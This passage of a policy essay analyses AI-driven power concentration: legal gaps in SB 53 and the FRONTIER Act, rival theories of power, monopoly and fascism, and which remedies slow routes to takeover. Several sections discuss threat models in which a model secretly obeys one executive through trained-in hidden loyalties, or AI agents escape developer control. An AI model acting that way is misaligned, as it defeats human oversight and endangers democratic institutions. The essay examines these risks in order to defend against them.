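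The state laws mostly do not cover coups. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. A model that followed every instruction while helping a president seize power without bloodshed would meet none of these conditions.

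This gap weakens the whistleblower protection too. An engineer who found that a model secretly obeyed one executive, which is what Forethought fears, might struggle to show that this was a catastrophic risk under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would help if the engineer reasonably believed that someone had broken the law. Legislators could close the gap by adding hidden loyalties to the dangers that developers must look for and employees may report, but the coalition didn't ask for this in any of its letters.

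States also cannot inspect the AI that federal agencies and the armed forces use. A little-noticed part of the FRONTIER Act is more relevant here. It would let one cabinet secretary, and no other federal official, restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a July summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer requested a hearing, courts could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy.

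That is more protection than Anthropic had when Lutnick restricted its models in June. But the bill limits only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who wanted to avoid the hearing could cite a different rule, as Lutnick did.

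## Where the cases agree and differ: rival concepts of power

Many of the disagreements between the four communities come from different ideas of what power is. Similar differences could also divide people over the FRONTIER Act, which would make a cabinet secretary justify an order restricting an AI model, even if that secretary had never given an unreasonable one. People who think of power as something one person does to another may find this requirement excessive, while those who think unchecked power is wrong in itself will find it necessary.

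### Changing what someone does

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A police officer who makes drivers turn off a road they would have stayed on has power over them, but a bystander who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would keep to the right anyway.

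Dahl measured the amount of power by subtracting one probability from another. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over that choice is

0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, a professor who can only ask has no power over it.

This method separates decisions that both sides in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic treated as one. The Pentagon got Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions, so it had power over those, but its threats did not make Anthropic give up the last two. Anthropic's alleged "veto" looks small by the same measure, because the court record contains no evidence that the Pentagon would otherwise have carried out mass surveillance, and another supplier was available within hours.

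But Dahl's method requires a decision to study. American agencies can buy location data without a warrant because Congress has not stopped them, and neither side in the negotiation could decide whether to allow this.

### Controlling the agenda and what people want

Two of Dahl's critics, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argued in 1962 that powerful people can also keep a question from coming up for decision. The social theorist Steven Lukes called this the second dimension of power. He added a third, the ability to shape what people believe and want so that they don't resist. In Lukes's view, exercising power in any of these ways means affecting other people against their interests.

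In Salvaggio's account of DOGE, power lies in controlling the agenda, because the promise of AI keeps people from asking whether a job should disappear. A researcher who looked only for votes that civil servants lost would miss this. But it is hard to prove that someone kept a question off the agenda, and unions, historians and judges did raise this one, though mostly after the cuts.

Chinese censorship shows how a government can influence what people want. The government doesn't have to stop citizens from joining a protest they never learn about, and those who don't notice the censorship have less reason to resent it. However, an outsider who sees no resistance can't easily tell whether people are content, misinformed or afraid. James Scott, who studied slavery and serfdom, argued that oppressed people often only pretend to consent. The unrest that Beraja and colleagues measured shows that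 many Chinese citizens knew what they objected to, despite the censorship.

### Structural power

The international relations scholar Susan Strange was interested in who sets the conditions under which everyone else has to act. In 1988 she defined this structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). She traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge, and used the idea to argue, against many scholars of the time, that the United States had not lost its dominant position.

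The concept fits the supply of computing power well. A Malaysian cloud company needs an American license to buy advanced chips, even if no American official has ever tried to influence it. The United States controls some of the knowledge and equipment that chip production depends on, so it can set the terms for companies it has never dealt with.

Structural power explains less about who makes a particular decision. The United States had the means to cut off Fable 5's foreign users, but a single cabinet secretary signed the order. Gwynn also reports that Strange is mainly criticized for disregarding international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states cooperate. A system in which several governments hold keys to a risky training run would be such a regime and might limit even the country that hosts the machines.

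Some theorists go further and say that social structures themselves have power over people. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) prefers to use the word "power" only for agents, and says that structures matter because they give some agents power over others. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment driven by competition. In Lazar's usage, that competition has no power over anyone, though the companies and AI systems that gain from it may.

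### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit revived a Roman idea of freedom. In an interview with Persuasion, he described the Romans' example of a slave whose master is kind and gullible. The slave does almost anything he likes, but he is not free, because he has a master. Pettit calls this domination, being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere. The master's kindness doesn't make him free, because the master could change his mind. The slave would be free only if there were a check that the master does not control, such as a law that courts enforce.

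Suppose an AI company's chief executive plants a hidden loyalty in an army's AI, as Forethought fears, and dies without using it. Dahl's definition of power covers what the executive could have done, but measuring that power his way would require someone to observe or estimate its effect. Pettit adds the moral claim that the citizens were already living under a master, even though nothing happened to them.

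This helps explain why good intentions don't reassure coup researchers. It doesn't help them judge how likely a coup is, since a harmless executive and a would-be dictator can have the same unchecked power. Critics also object that if the possibility of interference makes people unfree, hardly anyone is free, because a surgeon could harm a patient and a general could turn his troops on a city. Pettit can answer that laws and courts constrain the surgeon and the general, but then he has to say how reliable a check must be. An auditor who reads an AI system's records a month later might deter fraud but be too late to stop a coup.

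### Why the concepts do not match the communities

The communities do not each have their own concept of power. Antitrust lawyers look for changes in prices, which fits Dahl's concept, but they are not tied to it alone. Nor are AI ethics researchers tied only to Lukes's, and democracy campaigners are not the only ones who worry about domination.

The cases don't fit this scheme. Brandeis objected to businesses depending on a few bankers, even if the bankers treated them well. Khan wanted to limit Amazon while its prices were still low. Forethought wants outsiders to audit executives who have done nothing wrong. Like Pettit, the neo-Brandeisians and the coup researchers both reason about unchecked capacity. The neo-Brandeisians mostly want to check it by making sure people can take their business elsewhere, while Forethought puts more weight on auditors and on rules built into the models.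 Bork's followers want evidence of harm to consumers, which is closer to Dahl's view.

AI Now uses all of these ideas in one report. Amazon's warehouse workers keep moving because the company may fire them, which is power in Dahl's sense. Talk that AGI is inevitable discourages people from asking for anything else, as Lukes might expect. The cloud companies set the conditions for startups, and benefit claimants are subject to decisions that they cannot challenge. 80,000 Hours also warns of a kind of power close to Lukes's, in its story about AI advisers that quietly persuade both a government and its citizens.

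A person's concept of power therefore predicts what evidence they will accept better than their community does. Someone who thinks like Dahl looks for a decision that would have gone differently without the powerful party's influence. For someone who thinks like Pettit, a missing check on power is enough, so Forethought can make its case without citing an actual AI-enabled coup.

### When power exercised through AI is justified

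Lazar uses "automatic authorities" to mean automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by determining what those people may know, what they may have and what options they get. He judges such power by its degree, its scope (how much of a person's life it covers) and its concentration. An example of concentration is COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe sold to courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. By choosing one definition of fairness over another, Northpointe's chief executive could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions. Previously, people could do this only through legislatures and courts.

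Even if the tool made better decisions, Lazar would still object that it may restrict people's freedom, places some people above others who should be their equals, and takes decisions away from the public. He therefore asks what the power is for, who exercises it and how.

The "what" standard requires good ends, such as fair bail decisions. The "how" standard requires proper procedure, so people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and contest it, and those in charge should face review and possible dismissal. The "who" standard requires that those exercising power have the right to do so. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) calls the "how" standard legitimacy and the "who" standard authority, two words that philosophers often confuse.

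During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps could work on their phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar argues that even if this was the right balance, the health authorities of democratic countries should have made the choice.

Lutnick's order on Fable 5 had a plausible purpose, and he served an elected president, but it fails mainly on procedure because he gave Anthropic no explanation. Anthropic's refusal to help with mass surveillance had a good purpose, and the company stated its terms openly, but its authority to set limits for an army is doubtful.

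Lazar's standards also apply to the labs' ordinary work. *Lecture I* (2024) asks on what basis AI labs consider themselves democratically authorized to develop such disruptive technology at all. This question complicates the debate about a slowdown, because nobody elected Amodei either to slow AI down or to speed it up.

The "who" standard is the hardest to apply. Lazar says the more an institution matters in people's lives, the more its authority should come from the people it serves. A frontier model may serve people in a hundred countries, and it is unclear how they could authorize anything together. Voters in one country might also authorize the surveillance of foreigners, who have no vote there. Lazar allows that a good enough purpose can override the objections to power, but a president who invokes emergency powers would also claim to have such a purpose.

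### An index of power

In 2025 Lazar and four colleagues proposed a way to track these changes, the AI Power Disparity Index, which the Knight First Amendment Institute helped fund. They start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each pair of groups, they would use Dahl's categories to describe A's power over B:

- **Bases:** the resources A can draw on, such as data or money.
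- **Means:** what A does with them, such as funding research or passing a law.
- **Scope:** which of B's actions A can affect.
- **Degree:** how much A changes the probability of each action.
- **Costs:** what it costs A to exert influence, and what it costs B to comply.

Experts from all four groups would choose the indicators through the Delphi method, in which people answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the answers after each round. Anonymity should make it easier for a campaigner to disagree with a famous professor or a company's chief scientist. The finished index would include a profile of each group, scores for each relationship and a written report. Its designers do not want every group to have equal power, and think, for instance, that governments should have more power than companies to make regulations.

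The index has not been built yet, and doing so would take a lot of work. Four groups have 12 relationships, counting each direction separately. If the designers split the technology sector into ten companies, as they suggest they might, there would be 13 actors and 13 × 12 = 156 relationships. With two kinds of cost, each relationship has six entries, so the index would have 936 entries.

The entries would also be hard to combine. Dahl compared a professor who can make ten students attend a Friday exam with a police department that can stop half the drivers on nearby streets from overstaying their parking. He saw no valid way to say which had more power, because they affected different actions by different numbers of people. The index's designers accept that one number can't capture everything, but they hope to combine some of the scores.

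The index's choice of groups creates a bigger gap. A president who takes power from Congress and the courts keeps it within "government," so the government's overall scores might hardly change. "Civil society" covers both a wrongly accused benefit claimant and a well-funded campaign group. The designers also limit the index to power that people exercise. It might record a company's large amount of compute, but it would not be designed to count a secret command that nobody has used.

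### AI as a fourth holder of power

All the designers' groups consist of people. But in *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) also include some AI systems as holders of power, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They count a system as an actor if others have to arrange their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They don't claim that AI is conscious.

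They distinguish five kinds of power: economic power, control over information, influence over how people interpret that information, recognized authority, and physical force. They also list how each actor can restrain the others. For example, people can refuse to use AI, the state can ban it, and AI can weaken the state by changing faster than officials can regulate it. When one actor gains too much power, lawmakers should strengthen a check on it.

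AI's authority is fragile because it comes from the people who rely on AI. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had canceled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. The algorithm could not explain its mistake or promise to do better, as a minister can.

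The remedy in *The Digital Gorilla* follows James Madison, who helped design the American system of checks and balances. It would divide powers between local and central levels. For example, a community could refuse an AI system, while a central oversight body could demand documents and a central rule could ban letting AI decide asylum claims. AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it.

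The grading case is evidence both for and against the theory. Ministers chose the algorithm and then dropped it, so they were evidently able to override it. Calling such a system an actor could help the officials who chose it avoid blame. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled who should be accountable when AI causes harm. They also leave out authoritarian countries, where most of the cases that worry democracy campaigners occur.

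Lazar's test is stricter. He thinks an AI system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control. An army of robots that obeys a president would fail this test, because the power would belong to the president. A swarm of AI agents that escaped its developer would probably pass. The distinction determines whether the public would need to restrain the president or the machines.

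### The cases side by side

| Case | Actor feared | Evidence used | Time horizon | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now's report | Large technology companies, and the employers and officials who use their products | Documented harms, contracts, court rulings | Present | Breakups, bans, organized labor |
| Open Markets Institute on AI agents | Platform companies | Business deals, product lists, past conduct | Next few years | Equal access, audits, a duty to users |
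| Democracy groups on surveillance | Authoritarian governments, above all China's | Country scores, procurement records, tests of models | Present | Human-rights standards, support for activists |
| Forethought on coups | Heads of state, officers, AI executives | Past coups, scenarios, experiments | Next decade or so | Audits, rules in models, shared access |
| Salvaggio on DOGE | The Trump administration and technology companies | Officials' words and actions | Present | Open political opposition |
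| Computing power | Chip and cloud companies, or developers of dangerous AI | Supply chains, chip counts | Present and near future | Break up the concentration, or use it to regulate |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | AI executives or the military | Contract terms, emails, public statements | Mostly present | Elected officials' control, or legal limits on it |
| A joint slowdown | Labs that race or labs that collude | Incidents, forecasts, executives' statements | Months to a few years | Coordination, competition or a law |
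| Preemption of state laws | AI companies and federal officials | Local harms, forecasts of catastrophe | Present and future | Leave states free to regulate |

People in all these cases object to control by someone who doesn't have to answer for it. Even Hegseth and the ACLU agree on this in principle. They disagree about whom the powerful should answer to. Hegseth would say the president and the voters, the ACLU would add the courts, AI Now would add workers, and a competition lawyer would add customers who can leave.

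AI Now and the Open Markets Institute mostly want governments to restrain companies, while democracy campaigners and civil liberties groups worry about what governments will do with the companies' technology. Forethought worries about the power of both companies and governments.

The communities also disagree about whether to focus on present harms, such as the wrongful accusations against Michigan residents, or future ones, such as a coup. Only the present harms have victims who can testify. The disagreement is smaller for anyone who accepts Pettit's view, because unchecked power can already be a wrong today even if the disaster it might cause is ten years away.

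**Dispersing power or binding it.** Neo-Brandeisians want more companies to share the market, and opponents of preemption want more governments to make the rules. Sastry and colleagues would use the existing concentration among chip suppliers and bind developers with rules. These approaches often conflict, because a regulator can supervise three companies more easily than 300.

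## Does work on ordinary concentration reduce the catastrophic risk?

Most people who fight concentrated power focus on power that companies and governments already have. Antitrust lawyers want to separate cloud companies from AI developers, and civil liberties groups want agencies to get a warrant before they buy location data. Few of these people are trying to prevent a coup, but their work could still affect the risk of extreme power concentration.

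The spillover hypothesis is that measures against ordinary concentration also hinder a takeover, because a small group that wants lasting control needs some of the same money, data and machines. The irrelevance hypothesis is that work on ordinary concentration has other targets and leaves the routes to a takeover open. The backfire hypothesis is that some of this work makes a catastrophe more likely. All three could be true of a single remedy if it makes one way of taking power harder, makes another easier and doesn't affect a third.

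### Monopoly and fascism in Germany

The main historical argument for spillover dates from the Second World War. Senator Harley Kilgore wrote that German cartels' "funds and influence made possible Nazi seizure of power," and in 1944 President Roosevelt called the cartels "weapons of economic warfare," according to Crane (2023). The fear that concentrated industry could bring a dictatorship to power also helped persuade Congress to tighten American merger law in 1950.

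*How Monopoly Fascism Rose Again* (Knox, 2026) applies the argument to the United States under President Trump. Knox describes an exchange in which powerful companies support a ruler and the ruler lets them grow. His main current example is Amazon, which gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund after years of hostility between Trump and its founder, Jeff Bezos. Amazon's cloud services support immigration enforcement, and in June 2026 the company won a $2.5 billion contract from the Department of Homeland Security.

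These facts show that Amazon benefits from good relations with the government, but so do companies in healthy democracies, and immigration agencies had been paying Amazon for years. Knox's warning therefore depends heavily on the German precedent, especially the chemical company IG Farben. *History's Lessons about Monopolies and Fascism*, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's summary of his essay, quotes him as saying that "Farben made everything for the Nazis."

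Most historians reject the strongest version of the claim, that big business put Hitler in power. Henry Turner concluded that one could give business even a major role in the fall of Germany's interwar democracy "only through gross distortion", according to The New York Review of Books. The Niskanen Center cited this consensus against the legal scholar Tim Wu, who had linked monopoly to the rise of fascism, but conceded that concentration may have helped Hitler after he became chancellor in January 1933.

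Some researchers disagree with Turner. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The German Coal Industry and the Rise of Hitler* argues that coal industrialists played a key part in financing the Nazis. In the working paper behind it, Schoenbach quotes the industrialist Hugo Stinnes as saying in 1923 that "a dictator must be found." That was ten years before Hitler took office, so the quote is better evidence of hostility to democracy than of support for Hitler.

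*Betting on Hitler*, by Ferguson and Voth, found that one in seven listed firms, including many of the largest, had substantial links to the Nazi Party in early 1933. Between January and March, these firms' shares did 5% to 8% better than those of unconnected firms. Investors evidently expected Hitler to favor the connected firms, which fits the exchange Knox describes but doesn't show that the firms had put him in office.

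*Fascism and Monopoly* (Crane, 2020) accepts that big business mostly did not support Hitler before 1933, but finds that extreme concentration then helped him gain total control. *Antitrust and Democracy* (Crane, 2018), an earlier case study of IG Farben, explains how. German chemical companies formed cartels in 1904, combined them in 1916 and merged into a single corporation in 1925, so Hitler could later gain the industry by winning over a few people. When he became chancellor, he did not yet fully control the state or the army, and he needed money that did not pass through the government. On February 27, 1933, Farben gave the Nazi Party 400,000 reichsmarks, far more than any other company. Farben also owned newspapers and could direct a whole industry toward rearmament. Its managers had at first kept their distance from the Nazis, but began to cooperate when they decided that the company's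 profits depended on the regime.

Monopoly alone doesn't explain the dictatorship. Three American companies were larger than Farben, and the United States relaxed its antitrust laws during both world wars without becoming fascist. The order of events does support Crane, since Farben's monopoly was eight years old when Hitler took office, so he can't have created it.

Crane argues that a law concerned only with harm to consumers would have prohibited both the cartels and the 1925 merger, so Germany would not have needed a special antitrust law to protect democracy. This should encourage antitrust lawyers in general, though not neo-Brandeisians in particular. Crane cautions that his evidence is a single case, and he argues that no antitrust law could have stopped Farben and the regime once they had become intertwined.

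OpenAI and Anthropic became powerful mainly by building better models, which ordinary antitrust law allows, so the law that would have stopped Farben might not stop a dominant lab. Enforcers might also have much less time than they had with Farben, which took two decades to go from cartel to monopoly. Forethought fears that a lab whose AI can do AI research might pull far ahead before a court could rule.

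### Bargaining over information

Collective bargaining could weaken a dominant AI company without breaking it up. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that the people who produce information bargain together over its use.

Vincent and colleagues argue that competition pushes the price of information toward zero because anyone can copy it for almost nothing, even an investigation that took a reporter months. Most of the value then goes to whoever can collect and process the most information. AI strengthens this advantage because it can extract what is useful from almost any public source. At the extreme, they fear a "capital singularity," in which wealth, information and market power end up with very few actors or even one.

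They therefore want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool their rights and appoint representatives to negotiate with AI developers. The representatives would bargain over payment, what developers may do with the information, and what developers must report. For instance, a group of newspapers and hospitals could refuse to supply information to any lab that sold models for mass surveillance.

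The proposal needs legal protection because competing producers would be agreeing on terms of sale. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify that such joint ventures don't break antitrust law, much as Amodei wants a waiver for certain safety talks. They urge AI safety advocates to support the idea and doubt that regulation or open models would be enough. AI labs have the political influence to weaken regulation, they argue, and open models spread power only if they keep up with the best closed ones and people can afford to run them.

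Unlike a strike, a refusal to supply information could still hurt a company that no longer needed workers. But developers already hold enormous amounts of text, and they increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which depends less on new human writing. If AI learned mostly from its own successes, people who produce information would have little to withhold that developers needed. High prices for information could also favor the richest labs, since newcomers might be unable to pay them. And a data contract would be unlikely to deter an executive willing to overthrow a government.

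### Few people aim at the catastrophe

80,000 Hours gives the best-known statement of the irrelevance view. It says that much of the work governments, courts, universities and charities do helps prevent moderate concentrations of power, but that only a few dozen people work on the extreme, AI-driven kind. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million.

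These figures are a good reason to think that one more researcher could make a difference. Other people's work may still reduce the risk, because a measure can prevent something its supporters never thought about. 80,000 Hours itself recommends whistleblower protection and more openness about AI, which campaigners also want for other reasons.

Others see a closer link between present and future dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems could raise the risk of catastrophes from other sources, even before anyone builds a machine smarter than people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk.

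The details of a measure can still make it irrelevant to the catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, for example, gives whistleblowers the kind of protection that coup researchers want, but it doesn't cover warnings of a bloodless coup.

### How remedies could make matters worse

Antitrust enforcers want more competitors, which may intensify the race to develop AI. 80,000 Hours observes that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. If enforcers split one careful lab into three, each might release models sooner to keep up with the other two. The main danger would then be AI that escapes human control. But rushing also makes coups easier, because an army that fears falling behind has less time to check who its AI obeys.

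A monopoly would not necessarily be safer. 80,000 Hours points out that people might take greater risks to become the sole developer, or to stop someone else from doing so. It is unsure whether concentrated power would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall. It also notes that some measures avoid the conflict. For example, an audit for tampering with a model's goals can reveal either a human plot or an AI system with aims of its own.

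Safety measures can backfire by putting too much control in one place. An agency that can halt every lab can exempt one it favors, and a joint slowdown could protect the leading labs from competition.

Farben's history also shows a risk of cooperating across borders. Around 1930 the company set up a joint venture with Standard Oil, which agreed to hand over its patents and know-how on synthetic rubber. Farben promised nothing in return and delayed sharing what it knew as Germany rearmed. American development fell years behind, according to Crane, and the United States had to catch up at great expense after it entered the war. If democratic and authoritarian countries agreed to slow down AI, each side would similarly need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

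80,000 Hours worries that publicity about coups could help power-seekers, but it thinks work on audits or openness would be harder to misuse. This is an advantage of ordinary reforms, since a legislator can protect whistleblowers to prevent fraud without telling anyone how to plan a coup.

### Five remedies and four routes

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suggest testing such claims by dividing each path to catastrophe into steps and asking what could interrupt each one. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that path, but the overall risk may not fall if other paths remain open or share the same weakness.

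The table applies this approach to four routes to extreme power concentration. A remedy "blocks" a route if nobody can complete the route while the remedy is in force, "slows" it if the plotters need more time, money or luck, and "misses" it if their task stays about as easy as before.

| Route | Antitrust remedies | Surveillance limits | Public compute | Disclosure rules | Whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
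| Government AI that openly obeys a leader | Misses | Slows | Misses, or helps the leader | Slows | Mostly misses |
| Hidden loyalties | Slows | Misses | Slows slightly | Slows, if inspectors see the training data | Slows, and may stop a particular plot |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Slows | Misses | Slows, if large and independent | Slows | Slows |
| Gradual loss of influence | Could slow it or speed it up | Slows | Could slow it or speed it up | Slows | Misses |

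These are judgments, not measurements, but none of the five remedies reliably blocks any of the routes.

Antitrust law does little to stop a leader from making government AI obey him, because an army with five suppliers can order all five to put the president's commands first. Surveillance limits help early on, while a president still has to find out which officers and organizers might resist, but he can ignore the limits once he commands an obedient army. If he controlled public compute, he would not need a willing lab. Disclosure rules that covered the armed forces could let Congress cut off the money before the army used such a system. However, a popular president might announce the change openly, leaving whistleblowers little to reveal. A law against military AI that puts one person's orders above the law would come closer to preventing this. Forethought recommends such safeguards, but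 they are not part of the usual campaigns against monopoly or surveillance.

**Hidden loyalties.** If a single company's model runs the army, the tax office and the banks, one secret loyalty trained into it can affect all of them. Competition limits that reach and gives rival labs a reason to look for faults in each other's models. Limits on surveillance don't help, because the loyalty comes from how developers trained the model. Public compute would let universities run more tests, but the company would still have to give them access to the model. A published safety plan would not mention a secret loyalty, so disclosure works only if inspectors can examine the training data and code. If the lab still employed engineers, one who knew of the plot could end it by speaking out.

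**Exclusive access.** Equal-access rules make a company sell to everyone on the same terms, so they wouldn't apply to a model that a lab keeps for itself. Merger law could stop two labs from combining, but it probably wouldn't stop the government from combining them, because antitrust law generally doesn't cover monopolies that the state helps create, as Crane explains. American officials also put antitrust cases on hold during both world wars. Disclosure and whistleblowing could reveal that a secret model exists, but they wouldn't give others access to it. Public computing clusters could give others a comparable model only if they were nearly as large as the biggest private ones. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centers in democracies outside the United States so that more governments can run advanced AI.

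**Gradual loss of influence.** Antitrust remedies would spread profits among more owners, but competition pushes each company to replace its workers before its rivals do. Surveillance limits make it safer for people to organize while they still have something to bargain with. A government could use public compute to pay every citizen a share of the income from AI, but it could also earn so much that it no longer depended on taxpayers. Disclosure would help people see how many decisions officials had handed over to AI. A whistleblower could add little, since this route doesn't require anyone to break the law or keep a secret. Collective bargaining over information probably fits this route better than any other, because it could give people an income and some leverage after they have lost their jobs.

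### An invented calculation

A remedy that blocks one route to catastrophe but makes another more likely can be good or bad overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 4% chance that a company executive seizes lasting control, a 4% chance that a president does, and a 2% chance that most people gradually lose their influence. If only one of the three can happen, the total risk is 10%.

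The government now creates an agency to supervise AI labs. This cuts the executive's chances by a quarter, from 4 points to 3. It also gives the president a new way to control the labs, which raises his chances by an eighth, from 4 to 4.5. The total becomes

3 + 4.5 + 2 = 9.5.

The agency therefore reduces the risk slightly. The result depends on the side effect:

| Increase in the president's chances | President's risk | Total risk |
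|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 |
| One-eighth | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| One-quarter | 5 | 10 |
| One-half | 6 | 11 |

If the president's risk rises by more than one-quarter, the agency does more harm than good. If that risk had started at 8 points instead of 4, an increase of only one-eighth would have added one point and canceled the benefit.

Legislators can also reduce the side effect. If the agency had to defend its orders in court, and this halved the increase to one-sixteenth, the president's risk would be 4.25 and the total 9.25. Court review would lower the total by a quarter of a point even if it did nothing to restrain executives.

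The calculation treats the routes as separate, but they can combine, as 80,000 Hours warns. Weakening a company that might finance a president's takeover could therefore lower both risks. Nobody can estimate any of these effects to within an eighth, so two people can agree on everything the agency is meant to do and still disagree about whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Whether attention is limited

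Work on one danger could also draw attention away from the other. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." This advice makes most sense if people have a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying about extinction leaves them less concerned about discrimination or lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the convenient results.

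Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

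The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Headlines about existential risks raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The headlines also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them.

The only sign of distraction came from the second experiment, in May, which had 1,500 participants each in Britain and the United States. People who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

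Hoes and Gilardi ran a third experiment in June with 4,800 new American participants, partly to replicate the first two. The apparent distraction did not reappear, and the estimate was instead a small, statistically insignificant increase of 0.11 points. The effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe did replicate, at 0.25 points on the five-point scale, though it was weaker on a ten-point scale. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

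The experiments are good evidence that worrying more about one danger doesn't simply make people worry less about the other. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate one higher without rating the other lower, whereas a legislative committee with time for only one hearing has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also describe the existential story as AI escaping human control, so the results may not apply to news about executives or presidents who use AI to seize power. They also did not test whether talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction.

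*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes public concern from policy, and says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* is more skeptical about distraction, but accepts that it could happen when technology executives oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

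Policy can also favor one danger even when legislators attend to both. California's legislature passed both SB 53 and the No Robo Bosses Act, but Governor Newsom vetoed the latter, a workplace bill.

Public concern may not be limited, but researchers' time is, and someone who spends a year studying coups can't spend the same year studying welfare software. Roytburg and Miller found that collaborations between AI ethics and AI safety are scarce. This could reflect a sensible division of labor, but it could also mean that the two fields miss results they both need. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields' language is becoming more similar, though researchers can use the same words while working on different problems.

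Checking a government's AI for hidden loyalties would require expertise from both AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers have experience getting records from reluctant agencies and finding the people a system has harmed, and AI safety researchers have experience testing whether a model has hidden aims. Counts of joint papers and surveys of public opinion don't measure how much safer such a partnership would make people.
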